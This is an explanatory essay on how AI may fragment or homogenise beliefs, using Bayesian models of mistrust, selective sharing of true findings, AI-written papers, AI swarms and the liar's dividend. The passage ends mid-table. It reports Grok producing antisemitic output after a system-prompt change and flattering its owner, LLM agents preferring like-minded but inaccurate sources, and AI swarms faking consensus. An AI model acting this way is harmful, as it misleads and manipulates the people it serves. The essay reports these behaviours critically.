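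Hausfather also shows how crude steering can be. In 2025 xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Grok was soon producing antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Hausfather thinks this happened because text that describes itself as politically incorrect often also contains racist and otherwise offensive views, which the instruction brought in too. Such side effects could deter companies from steering their models, since few businesses want a product like that. But owners may learn to steer a model on a few topics without changing how it handles others. He notes that a later version of Grok behaved reasonably except when users asked about Musk, whom it rated fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

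Steering could also affect the reference works that people and models learn from. Hausfather says that Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, is intended to replace Wikipedia in the training of some future models. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns more generally that one AI system may report a piece of news that others absorb and repeat until it contaminates the sources everyone uses to check claims. If a slanted model wrote an encyclopedia and a second model learned from it, the two would agree, and a reader might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. How much this happens has yet to be measured.

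Hausfather expects the strongest models to stay close to expert consensus while weaker, more ideological ones attract users who want them. How much that would divide people depends on how much weight those users give to answers from the models everyone else uses. If they still give them some, the evidence can move them back toward the consensus.

### Mistrust of the same evidence

Mistrust can keep people from agreeing even when they see the same data. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models how this happens, prompted by a long dispute over Lyme disease. Some doctors believe the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and that long courses help, while most doctors doubt both claims. Each side can read the other's studies, and most of the doctors involved want to help patients, yet each side regards the other as incompetent or compromised.

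In the model, doctors choose between an established treatment that succeeds half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. The new one is better, but the doctors don't know that. Each doctor uses whichever treatment seems more promising and reports the results to everyone. Only the new treatment yields informative results, since everyone already knows how well the old one works.

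The doctors treat one another's reports as uncertain. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the new treatment is better and *E* the reported results. Write P for a doctor's credence before the report and P′ for the credence after it. The updating rule, known as Jeffrey's rule, is:

P′(*H*) = P(*H* given *E*) × P′(*E*) + P(*H* given not-*E*) × P′(not-*E*)

Here P′(*E*) is how far the doctor believes that the reported results really occurred. O'Connor and Weatherall let it fall with *d*, the distance between the two doctors' credences in *H*:

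P′(*E*) = 1 − min(1, *m* × *d*) × (1 − P(*E*))

The number *m* sets how quickly disagreement turns into mistrust. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a simpler form. If *w* is the smaller of 1 and *m* × *d*, then:

new credence = (1 − *w*) × credence if the report were fully trusted + *w* × old credence

A doctor who agrees perfectly with the source has *w* = 0 and accepts the report in full. Once *w* reaches 1, the report has no effect.

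Suppose the new treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time, and *m* is 2. Doctors at North Hospital begin with a credence of 0.6 that it is better, and doctors at South Hospital begin at 0.2. The North doctors try it on ten patients, and seven recover. Each recovery has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, so the seven recoveries and three failures together have a ratio of 1.5⁴, about 5. The North doctors' credence rises to 0.88.

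With full trust, South would move to 0.56 and start using the treatment. But the hospitals began 0.4 apart, so *w* is 0.8 and South moves only to 0.2 × 0.56 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.27. The gap is now 0.61, which raises *w* to 1, so South ignores everything North reports from then on. The table assumes that North's next ten patients do equally well.

| Credence that the new treatment is better | At the start | After 10 patients | After 20 patients |
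|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| South, if it trusted North fully | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| South, with *m* = 2 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Both hospitals' beliefs moved closer to the truth after the first report, but North's moved so much faster that South stopped listening to North. South's credence is below 0.5, so it never tries the treatment or collects results of its own that might change its mind.

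O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 doctors under many combinations of settings, running each combination 1,000 times. Without mistrust, every community reached a consensus, usually the right one. When the doctors ignored reports from colleagues whose beliefs differed too much from their own, about half of all runs ended in stable polarisation, 40% in a true consensus and 10% in a false one. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against reading much into these percentages, which depend on the settings. A single permanent holdout was also enough for a run to count as polarised. A firmer result is that stable polarisation requires *m* to exceed 1. At exactly 1, the doctors always agreed in the end, though they took two to three times as long as without mistrust. At higher values of *m*, more of them ended up believing the falsehood.

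In a more extreme version, doctors who mistrusted a source enough took its favourable reports as a reason to believe the opposite. This made polarisation slightly more common and moved the two camps towards complete certainty in opposite views.

One may object that no careful reasoner would follow this rule. If South had received North's twenty results in one report, it would have ended at 0.33 instead of 0.27, although the patients and outcomes were identical. The rule also lets doctors use their present opinion to dismiss evidence that might correct it. O'Connor and Weatherall don't claim the rule is fully rational, only understandable, because people who can't inspect a colleague's work must judge it somehow. The objection suggests a remedy. People could judge sources by their record on questions whose answers everyone can check, instead of by whether the sources agree with them. Mistrust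 does harm in the model partly because every simulated doctor reports honestly, whereas some mistrust is protective when participants are trying to mislead.

Mistrust can also spread from one topic to another. *Modeling How False Beliefs Spread*, by O'Connor and Weatherall, describes a later version of the model in which agents who agree on one topic also trust each other's evidence on unrelated ones. The agents form factions that share a whole set of beliefs, even though nobody coordinates them and the topics have no logical connection. This might help explain why Americans divided along party lines over whether the drug hydroxychloroquine worked against COVID-19. By the same logic, someone who distrusts a chatbot's politics may also dismiss what it reports about a medicine.

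### Whether AI agents favour those who agree with them

If AI agents exchange evidence on people's behalf, it matters whether they discount evidence the way people do. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea, 2025) repeated a 1966 psychology experiment with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. In the original, each participant discussed an issue with four people, two who agreed with them and two who disagreed, and then chose two of the four for coffee or as future colleagues. Choosing at random from the six possible pairs would select both people who agreed 17% of the time. The human participants chose that pair 20% to 40% of the time in the campus version and about 60% in the workplace version. The AI agents chose it more often, on average 93% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 67% with Qwen and 66% with Llama.

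A second experiment tests more directly how agents weigh evidence, rather than whose company they choose. Borah and colleagues gave each agent a political identity and a meaningless task, deciding whether sentences contained a made-up "Merlin" pattern. The agent saw the politics of four sources and how well they performed on the task. It later answered a question itself and chose a source to consult. When choosing between a like-minded source that was right half the time and an opponent that was right 80% of the time, the agents picked the like-minded source in at least 70% of cases. That source did no better than guessing on a true-or-false question, so the agents passed up useful evidence for a source that offered none. Their confidence also rose more often after they consulted a like-minded source.

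In a third test, groups of four agents with the same party identity judged whether political news items were true, and became less accurate after discussion. Measures borrowed from social psychology helped, including mixing the groups and prompting agents to think about accuracy. The best measures reduced the spread of misinformation by up to 37% and improved learning by 11%.

However, Borah and colleagues instructed these agents to act as Democrats or Republicans, and a model trained on a lot of text about partisans may simply be portraying one convincingly. All three models are also several generations old. The results are a reason to be careful about assigning political identities to agents or letting them adopt their users' identities, but they don't establish that an ordinary assistant distrusts those who disagree with it.

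### The opposite worry

Many researchers fear that AI will make people think too much alike. In the 30-author review *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) conclude that feedback loops among people and AI systems already drive homogenisation and "may potentially lead to fragmentation". People absorb what AI systems produce, and later systems learn from what those people write, which narrows the range of ideas available to both.

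*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) cites controlled studies in which generative AI improved the quality or novelty of each person's work but made different people's work more similar. It warns of a "monoculture of advice" that would be hard to reverse. Developers can remove AI-written text from their training data, but that won't restore the independence of people whose choices already follow AI advice. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* adds that widespread use of similar agents could also favour particular ways of gathering information and weighing evidence.

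A group is less able to catch errors when its members receive similar answers. Suppose Alice, Bob and Dana each ask a separate source that is right 80% of the time, and the sources err independently. The majority answer will be right about 90% of the time. If all three instead receive the same answer from one equally accurate assistant, they will be right 80% of the time, and their agreement will make them more confident than they should be.

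So far, the evidence for homogenisation is stronger than the evidence for fragmentation. Experiments have directly measured a loss of variety, while tests of whether AI systems' answers change with the user's identity found mostly small shifts. But Yang and colleagues' comparison covers only feedback loops, so private exposure or politically steered models might still divide people in other ways. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* describes a scenario in which people become isolated with their own AI systems, drawn in by the intensity of a one-to-one relationship. A study of essays or stories would not detect that effect.

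The two outcomes can also occur together. Followers of two rival chatbots could become more alike within each camp while the camps drift apart. Or millions of people could receive the same answer in private without knowing that others had too, and so agree without having common ground. Hausfather hopes that chatbots will bring people back to a shared reality, which would also be a form of homogenisation, and a welcome one where the experts are right. *The social consequences of AI delegation* treats it as an open question when shared AI input makes decisions converge, when it makes them more idiosyncratic and when it improves them.

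### When separation helps a group

A group that shares everything immediately can be worse at finding the truth than one that shares less. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found this in simulations like O'Connor and Weatherall's, except that the inquirers fully trusted one another. Communities in which each inquirer heard from only a few others settled on the better option more often than those in which everyone heard from everyone.

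For example, suppose the hospitals North, South and East all start with a credence of 0.55 that the new treatment is better. North tries it first and has bad luck, as only three of its ten patients recover. If North tells the other two, all three lower their credence to 0.19 and abandon the treatment. They then collect no more results, so they don't discover their mistake.

Now suppose that North and East each communicate only with South. East doesn't hear about North's bad results, so it keeps using the treatment, and seven of its ten patients recover. For South, this exactly cancels North's result and returns South's confidence in the treatment to 0.55. South starts using the treatment, and one equally good set of results from South would persuade North to use it again. Because North and East weren't linked, East kept its accurate belief long enough for it to spread.

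Stubbornness can have a similar effect, as long as people still share what they find. *Modeling How False Beliefs Spread* describes work by Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, who showed that a research community can do better when its members cling unreasonably to different theories than when each sensibly pursues the most promising one, because together they test more possibilities.

Rosenstock and colleagues (2017) found that the benefit of separation appears only when the problem is hard, for instance because the options are nearly equal or each test is small. When the evidence is clear, a run of bad luck is unlikely to last long enough to mislead everyone, so separation only slows the spread of results. Complete isolation doesn't help either, because people who start out wrong never receive the results that would correct them.

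Mistrust can cancel the benefit even when the links are in place. If South discounts reports with *m* = 2, East's good results raise South's belief only from 0.19 to 0.30. East's belief has risen to 0.86, so the gap is now more than 0.5 and South stops listening. The accurate belief never spreads beyond East, even though the same network saved the treatment before.

If these models apply to groups that use AI systems, such groups should benefit from sources that gather evidence separately and then share it in a form others can check. Three copies of one assistant would add little variety. With three rival assistants whose users dismiss one another's evidence, each camp would be left with its own mistakes. The simulated doctors are much simpler than people or language models. They also always report their results honestly and completely, so the simulations don't cover groups whose sources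 report only the convenient results, even if every reported result is true.

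## How selected true findings create false doubt

People can mislead others without reporting anything false, by passing on only the results that suit them. The tobacco industry did this for decades. A simulation by three philosophers of science helps explain why the method works even on people who update their beliefs correctly on all the evidence they see. AI systems have since made several steps of the method easier.

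### The tobacco strategy

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the most widely circulated publication in the world, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". Six months later, doctors at a New York hospital completed a study in which mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours, and national newspapers reported the result. The heads of six large American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and agreed in December 1953 to counter the research with research of their own. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, officially to support research on smoking and health. It mainly found, funded and promoted work that contradicted the growing consensus that smoking kills.

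The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway reconstructed this campaign in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), using industry documents released through lawsuits in the 1990s. They call the method the tobacco strategy. The companies' own research had already linked smoking to disease, so the companies aimed to delay regulation by making the question look unsettled.

The strategy had two main parts. In selective sharing, the industry publicised independent research that happened to favour it. The committee sent one pamphlet of such research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. In biased production, the industry paid for more research and published only the results that helped it.

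The research could be sound. The committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. This true finding was useful to cigarette makers because it gave them something else to blame for the disease.

It is hard to tell from history alone how much the strategy achieved. Regulation might have been slow even without it, because smoking was part of everyday life, including for doctors and legislators, and tobacco companies gave generously to politicians.

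### A model with a propagandist

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a simulation that isolates the strategy from those other influences. It resembles the previous section's model of mistrustful doctors, except that the scientists trust one another fully. They choose between a familiar option (A) that succeeds half the time and a new one (B) that is slightly better, and only those who favour B test it. Each scientist starts with a random credence that B is better. In each round, the scientists run a fixed number of trials, share the results with their neighbours in the network and update their credences by Bayes' rule, the first section's rule for updating odds.

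The model adds policy makers, who do no research, and a propagandist. Each policy maker hears from some of the scientists and starts out sceptical, with a credence between 0 and 0.5 that B is better. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends the policy makers only those that favour A, but never alters data or influences the scientists. The policy makers treat everything they receive as ordinary evidence.

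Weatherall and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and looked at the runs in which the scientists reached the truth. The policy makers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists' when there was no propagandist. But when a propagandist was added, the scientists in many settings became almost certain that B was better while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse.

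### Twenty studies and one policy maker

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and twenty scientists each test it ten times, with these results:

| Successes out of ten | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

As in the doctors' trials, each success has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the higher rate and each failure 1/1.5, so only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters. Together the studies contain 120 successes and 80 failures, which gives a ratio of 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million to 1, nearly conclusive evidence for the higher rate.

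Suppose a policy maker starts at 0.5 and hears from one scientist, whose study had six successes. The propagandist then sends the policy maker the three studies that had four successes each.

| What the policy maker has seen | Successes and failures | Odds that the rate is 0.6 | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One study with six successes | 6 and 4 | 2.25 to 1 | 0.69 |
| The same study and the three chosen ones | 18 and 22 | 0.20 to 1 | 0.16 |
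| All twenty studies | 120 and 80 | 11 million to 1 | almost 1 |

All four studies are genuine and her arithmetic is correct. Chance can explain the three unfavourable studies. When B works 60% of the time, about 17% of ten-trial studies will have more failures than successes, so twenty scientists should produce about three.

She mistakenly treats a selected sample as a random one. A study with four successes would count against B if it had reached her by chance, but the propagandist was going to send her any such study that existed. She has learned only that someone who searched the other nineteen studies found at least three with more failures than successes. The probability of that is about 0.63 if B works 60% of the time and almost 1 if it works 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.63, so her credence should fall only from 0.69 to 0.59. If the propagandist had searched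 a hundred studies, finding three would have been almost certain either way, and her credence should have stayed at 0.69.

### What makes policy makers easier to mislead

Weatherall and colleagues describe the contest as a tug of war. In each round, the scientists' evidence multiplies a policy maker's credence by a number that is above 1 on average, and the propagandist's evidence multiplies it by a number below 1. She drifts towards the truth only if the scientists' pull is stronger.

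In the example, the pulls can be measured in successes minus failures. An average study has two more successes than failures, so each scientist she hears adds 2 per round. The propagandist finds an unfavourable study from one scientist in six, with 2.8 more failures than successes on average. Across twenty scientists, that subtracts about 9.4 per round. She has to hear at least five of them to move towards the truth. The same calculation for other success rates and study sizes, once all twenty scientists are testing B, gives very different answers:

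| B's success rate | Trials per study | Studies favouring A | Scientists she must hear, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 26% | 16 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 17% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 5% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 40% | more than 20 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 2% | 1 |

In the simulations, too, policy makers were harder to deceive when they heard from more scientists, when B was clearly better than A, and when each study was large. In medical research, the better option is often less clear because human bodies vary, and many studies are small.

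Hiring more scientists does not reliably help. If the community grows from twenty to fifty and the policy maker still hears only five, the scientists she hears still add 10 per round, but the propagandist now subtracts 23.5. More research can therefore leave the public worse informed, because it produces more stray results for the propagandist to publicise. This happened often in the simulations but not always, since the size of the community also affects how quickly it reaches agreement.

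As the previous section described, scientists can benefit from communicating less, because they don't all abandon a good idea after the same bad luck. But a slower consensus also gives the propagandist more rounds in which to influence policy makers. When B succeeded 55% of the time, against 50% for the other option, and each study had only five trials, policy makers did better if all the scientists talked to one another and settled the matter quickly. When B succeeded 70% of the time and each study had twenty trials, policy makers did better with a slower debate, because they were learning from the scientists throughout.

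Some of the propagandist's power comes from double counting. A policy maker may hear of the same study from both the scientist who ran it and the propagandist, and count it twice. This is why a policy maker in the table who hears all twenty scientists can still be misled by single-trial studies. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker, especially against policy makers who heard many scientists, but the overall pattern remained.

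### Funding research and balancing it

In a second version of the model, the propagandist runs honest experiments but publishes only those that favour A. The propagandist does best by making each study as small as possible. If B's success rate is 0.6, a single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B, leaving nothing to publish. If the same trials were split into 1,000 studies of one trial each, about 400 would report a failure, and the propagandist could publish those.

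Yet funding research is often less effective than sharing other people's. It costs more, and readers may discount the results once they learn who paid. A large scientific community working on a hard problem produces plenty of results that serve the same purpose for free.

Companies can also fund independent scientists whose methods already tend to produce favourable results, which the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call industrial selection. In one case they discuss, the industry funded researchers who tested a class of heart drugs by whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, and who found them highly successful. Later studies, which the industry had not funded, counted deaths and showed that the drugs were killing patients.

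Even someone with no stake in the outcome can distort the evidence. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to present controversial issues in a balanced way, and according to Oreskes and Conway, the tobacco industry used it to demand airtime. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything, and never faster than when the journalist picked two results at random. In the example, two studies picked at random have on average four more successes than failures between them, while a balanced pair has about one more.

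No simulation can show that the strategy delayed tobacco regulation. Weatherall and colleagues claim that the strategy can work, and that this, together with the historical record, gives strong reason to think it did. The policy makers in their model are unusually naive, since they never ask how the propagandist chose the studies. Real policy makers sometimes ask, but they weigh what they hear less consistently than Bayes' rule requires.

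### Cheaper papers

Companies commissioned favourable papers long before language models existed. In *We risk a deluge of AI-written 'science' pushing corporate interests*, Comerford (2025) recounts how the drug company Wyeth paid a medical communications firm to write articles promoting its hormone drugs. The articles appeared under the names of leading doctors, and readers had no way of knowing who had commissioned them. Comerford worries that AI has brought the cost of such work close to zero. He estimates that one person can now produce several plausible papers in a few hours, whereas a single paper used to take months.

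The best-known AI-written case is a climate change paper that named the chatbot Grok 3 beta as its lead author. The journal *Science of Climate Change* accepted it in March 2025. The paper, *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Cohler, Legates and colleagues, 2025), argues that natural processes explain the changes in climate that most scientists attribute to human emissions.

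Some of the paper's argument uses accurate figures but omits the facts needed to interpret them. The paper puts human emissions at about 4% of the carbon that circulates each year, which is roughly right. But natural processes absorb about as much carbon as they release, so a small surplus from human emissions builds up year after year. The paper also criticises the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for relying on one reconstruction of the sun's output when 27 exist, but then favours the reconstructions that vary most, which support its conclusion.

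The paper also draws on disputed research, so it isn't a pure case of selected true findings. AFP's *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial* reports that the paper's references include contested work by co-author Willie Soon, who has received more than a million dollars from the fossil fuel industry, and by Hermann Harde, the journal's editor-in-chief.

The journal accepted the paper twelve days after submission. Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* reports that the journal's stated purpose is to publish work that contradicts the IPCC's hypotheses, and that three databases of scientific literature do not list it. Anyone who treats such a journal as a fair sample of climate science makes the same mistake as the policy maker.

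The paper still spread widely. A blog post promoting it drew more than a million views, and one website announced that the paper had "confirmed" climate change to be a hoax. The Alaska Legislature's online document store holds a copy, though this doesn't show that any legislator relied on it.

Crediting Grok as an author helped present the argument as neutral. Such credit is unusual, since many journals forbid it on the grounds that software can't take responsibility for errors. Elisabeth Bik, who investigates scientific misconduct, told AFP that the paper lists its datasets but not its prompts, so nobody can tell what the human authors asked Grok to do. Oreskes called the use of AI a ploy to make an old, false argument seem new. Papers making the same case existed well before chatbots, so the episode is better evidence that AI can help promote an argument than that it makes research easier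 to produce.

In 2026, Cohler, Legates, Soon and others published a sequel in the same journal, claiming that there are too few measurements to tell whether the oceans are warming. Mother Jones' *A Clarinetist, a High School Student, and Some Climate Deniers* describes the paper and the reaction to it. The measurements come from nearly 4,000 robotic floats. Henri Drake, an earth scientist, explained that the system's designers chose that number because it would measure the warming precisely enough. The authors credited Grok, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT with drafting, research and "critical independent 'peer review'". Asking chatbots to review one's own paper is a poor substitute for independent review, particularly if the authors decide which comments to act on.

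Cohler posted a screenshot showing more than 5,000 posts about the paper on one platform. Drake thinks scientists shouldn't try to answer every such paper, because refuting nonsense takes about ten times the effort of producing it. But a reader who finds the paper may then find no reply to it.

### Cheaper searches for a useful result

AI can also help people find results that suit them. The clearest sign of a change comes from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a large public dataset on the health of Americans. Its latest edition has more than 700 variables, and free software can load them into analysis programs. If a researcher tests 700 variables that have no real connection to depression, about 35 will look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

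Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers that used NHANES to link one factor to one health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

Twenty-eight of the papers reported a factor associated with depression. Each reported its result as if its test were the only one. When Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 as a single investigation and applied a standard correction for multiple testing, only 13 of the associations remained significant. The right number of tests to correct for is debatable, but any tests that the researchers ran and never published would weaken the results further.

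Many papers also used only some of the available years of data without saying why. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, four used all the available data, which ran from 1999 to 2020. Two of the others linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020. Choosing the years after seeing the results is a form of biased production within a single dataset.

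These papers need not be propaganda. Suchak and colleagues suspect paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers, and Comerford points out that academics have their own career reasons to publish more. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the counts alone aren't enough to tell which papers AI helped to produce. Comerford fears that businesses may use such studies to promote their products, but he doesn't document this. The papers matter here because they add to the studies anyone can choose from. They also take up reviewers' time, and *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) notes reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals.

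Someone who dislikes a body of research can also search it for flaws. Tony Cox, a risk analyst who advised the first Trump administration, is developing an AI tool that reviews studies of pollution and health, with funding from the American Chemistry Council, an industry group. Environmental Health News' *New AI tool raises concerns over industry's ability to sow doubt* reports that Cox wants the tool to separate correlation from causation, but critics say it could automate the old tactic of casting doubt on evidence of harm. They also point to emails that show him working closely with industry groups.

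Cox's aim is legitimate in itself. Pollution researchers usually can't assign people at random to breathe dirty air, so other differences between people may explain part of a result. A tool that applied the same standard to every study, including those that find no harm, could help regulators.

Accurate objections can create false doubt when a critic applies them unevenly. Suppose all twenty studies in the earlier example share the same modest flaw, and a critic rejects only the thirteen that favour B. The remaining seven have 32 successes and 38 failures. A policy maker whose credence that B works 60% of the time started at 0.5 would then lower it to 0.08. Chris Frey, an engineering professor at North Carolina State University, similarly says that science denial often contains valid points but overemphasises some and omits others. Knowing who funded Cox's tool isn't enough to tell whether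 it applies objections unevenly. A fair test would give it pairs of studies that use the same methods but reach opposite conclusions.

### Cheaper voices

A propagandist may need only one unfavourable study. If the policy maker hears about it from three people and takes each account for separate research, her confidence again falls to 0.16. AI could pose as large numbers of such people.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts could often be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. Agents with different personalities, slang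 and posting habits would be harder to spot.

Such a swarm could create what Schroeder and colleagues call synthetic consensus, in which apparently independent people in many communities seem to agree. A crowd's combined judgement can beat an expert's only if its members judge separately, so a thousand accounts run by one operator should count as one judgement. Schroeder and colleagues also imagine a swarm gradually spreading doubt about courts, statistics offices or electoral commissions until postponing an election seems reasonable.

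Parts of this have already happened. Schroeder and colleagues report that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect the articles as training data. A later section covers how planted material affects AI systems.

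The larger harms to democracy are forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues say these forecasts depend on how platforms rank content and make money, and they mention trends in the other direction, such as growing scepticism about unverified posts. Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter also gives reason for caution, because just 1% of users saw 70% of the material and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human labour limited that operation and that it may also have aimed to spread distrust, which those measures would miss. AI removes much of the labour cost, but a message still has to reach people who don't already agree with it.

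Concern about swarms can itself be used to spread doubt. People may dismiss a real grassroots movement as a network of bots, and Schroeder and colleagues note that some swarm operators might welcome being exposed because it makes everyone suspicious.

### Testing the remedies

It is hard to defend against propagandists by ignoring them, because they are often credentialed scientists and some are sincere. Discounting everyone whose conclusions seem wrong would bring back the mistrust that split the doctors in the previous section.

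In the model, policy makers formed more accurate beliefs when a few scientists ran large studies than when many ran small ones, even though the total number of trials was the same. In the example, raising the size of each study from ten trials to a hundred cuts the share of unfavourable studies from 17% to 2%. Weatherall and colleagues therefore want funders to support fewer, stronger studies, and universities to reward quality over the number of papers. Scientists could also combine small studies before publishing them, so that nobody can pick out a stray result.

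Larger studies help less when the effect is tiny. If B's advantage is only about 0.001, the share of studies that favour A rises with study size across the range Weatherall and colleagues examined, up to 1,000 trials per study. Large studies also don't protect against every kind of selection. Each edition of NHANES aims to recruit around 10,000 people, but it has so many variables that researchers can still draw chance findings from it. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, lists small studies as a cause of false findings alongside the number of relationships tested, flexible methods and financial interests. If the heart drug trials had been larger but still measured only heartbeats, they would have made the wrong answer more convincing.

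Pooling the evidence defeats selective sharing almost completely. If the policy maker sees all twenty studies and counts the propagandist's three a second time, the odds still favour B by about a million to one. But pooling can't correct for results that were never published. If the propagandist runs 100 trials as separate studies and publishes only the 40 or so that fail, the pool holds 120 successes and 120 failures, and the policy maker's probability for B returns to 0.5. The propagandist has cancelled all the scientists' evidence with half as many trials as they ran. The same problem arises without a propagandist when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished.

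Researchers dispute how much confidence pooled evidence deserves. Ioannidis used simulations to argue that most published claims are more likely to be false than true. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect. But they object that his model gives even meta-analyses too little weight, so that under it no study could provide more than modest evidence. Their objection matters beyond statistics because a propagandist can use a blanket claim that most research is false to dismiss any study.

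Disclosing how the findings were selected addresses the mistake directly. The policy maker whose confidence fell to 0.16 would have stopped at 0.59 if she had known that the three studies were picked from nineteen. Learning only who paid the propagandist would not have told her that. She needed to know how many results the propagandist could choose from and what rule the propagandist used to choose them.

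Researchers can supply this information for new studies by publishing their plan before collecting data, so that readers can tell if results later go missing. They can also run a specification curve analysis, which repeats a calculation under every reasonable choice of method, such as each possible range of years, and shows how often the finding holds. Comerford reports that some journals now require authors who use AI-ready datasets to cite all similar analyses and disclose how they used AI. These rules apply only to researchers who publish in those journals, not to a lobbyist who emails three published papers to a minister.

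The minister's staff would have to find the other seventeen studies themselves. AI could make that search easier too, if the tools that trace claims to their sources also look for opposing evidence. Checking a study also takes work, because someone must compare its plans, data and code with the finished paper. Comerford argues that peer review will have to reward reviewers for the quality of this work, because the present system seems poorly equipped for the surge in papers he expects from AI.

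## How the possibility of forgery discredits real recordings

Neighbours, voters and judges often settle disputes with recordings, which everyone can watch and which used to be hard to fake. Generative AI has made convincing forgeries easy to make, so someone caught on camera can now claim that the recording is fake. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake when everyone knows that fakes exist.

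A deepfake is a realistic recording, made or altered with AI, in which real people appear to say or do things they never said or did. The law professors Chesney and Citron point out that a liar could make one to contradict an accusation, but someone might expose the forgery. Calling an authentic recording a deepfake is safer and requires no technology. They also noticed that this denial becomes more believable as the public learns more about deepfakes.

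### A forgery that nobody made

Suppose the neighbours pinned a rain warning to the noticeboard and it disappeared, and a phone video then seems to show Carl, the ice cream seller, tearing it down. Before seeing the video, Alice has a credence of 0.5 that he did it. If he did, there was a 30% chance that someone would film him. If he didn't, there was a 0.3% chance that someone would forge a video of it. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.003, or 100, so her credence rises to about 0.99.

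Carl says the video is a deepfake and that such things are everywhere now. The effect on Alice depends on how common she comes to think forgeries are:

| Chance of a forged video if Carl is innocent | Likelihood ratio | Alice's credence that he did it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 100 | 0.99 |
| 3% | 10 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.50 |

If the true rate of forgery is 0.3% and Carl persuades her that it is 10%, her confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.75 without anyone forging anything. If the neighbours had agreed to act only above 0.8, that drop is enough to stop them from acting against him.

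Alice may be right to be more doubtful. If forgeries appear in 10% of such cases, 0.75 is the right answer and anyone who stays at 0.99 is overconfident. In that case, forgers have made every genuine video less useful, and Carl is only exploiting that.

His denial could also count as evidence. Suppose innocent people always deny an accusation and guilty people deny it half the time. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 for guilt and would lower Alice's credence from 0.75 to 0.6. But once guilty people learn that denial helps them, they will always deny too, and Alice should go back to 0.75. Innocent people shown in forged recordings lose the most from this, because their truthful denials no longer help them.

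A second video would help if another neighbour had filmed the scene independently. At a forgery rate of 10%, two independent videos have a combined ratio of 9 and raise Alice's probability to 0.9. Two videos from the same anonymous account would not raise her probability that far, because one forger could have made both.

### What politicians gain by crying fake

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such denials work, using five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some read a transcript and others watched the video. The researchers then showed some participants a reply they had invented for the politician.

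One kind of reply appealed to uncertainty. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* gives its wording as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other kind blamed political opponents to rally the politician's supporters. A comparison group saw no reply. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

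The first experiment (2,503 people, February 2021) and its exact repetition (4,432 people, November 2022) compared text with video. The table shows the change in support relative to no reply, in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out people's answers were. Political psychologists consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Reply | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
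|---|---|---|---|---|
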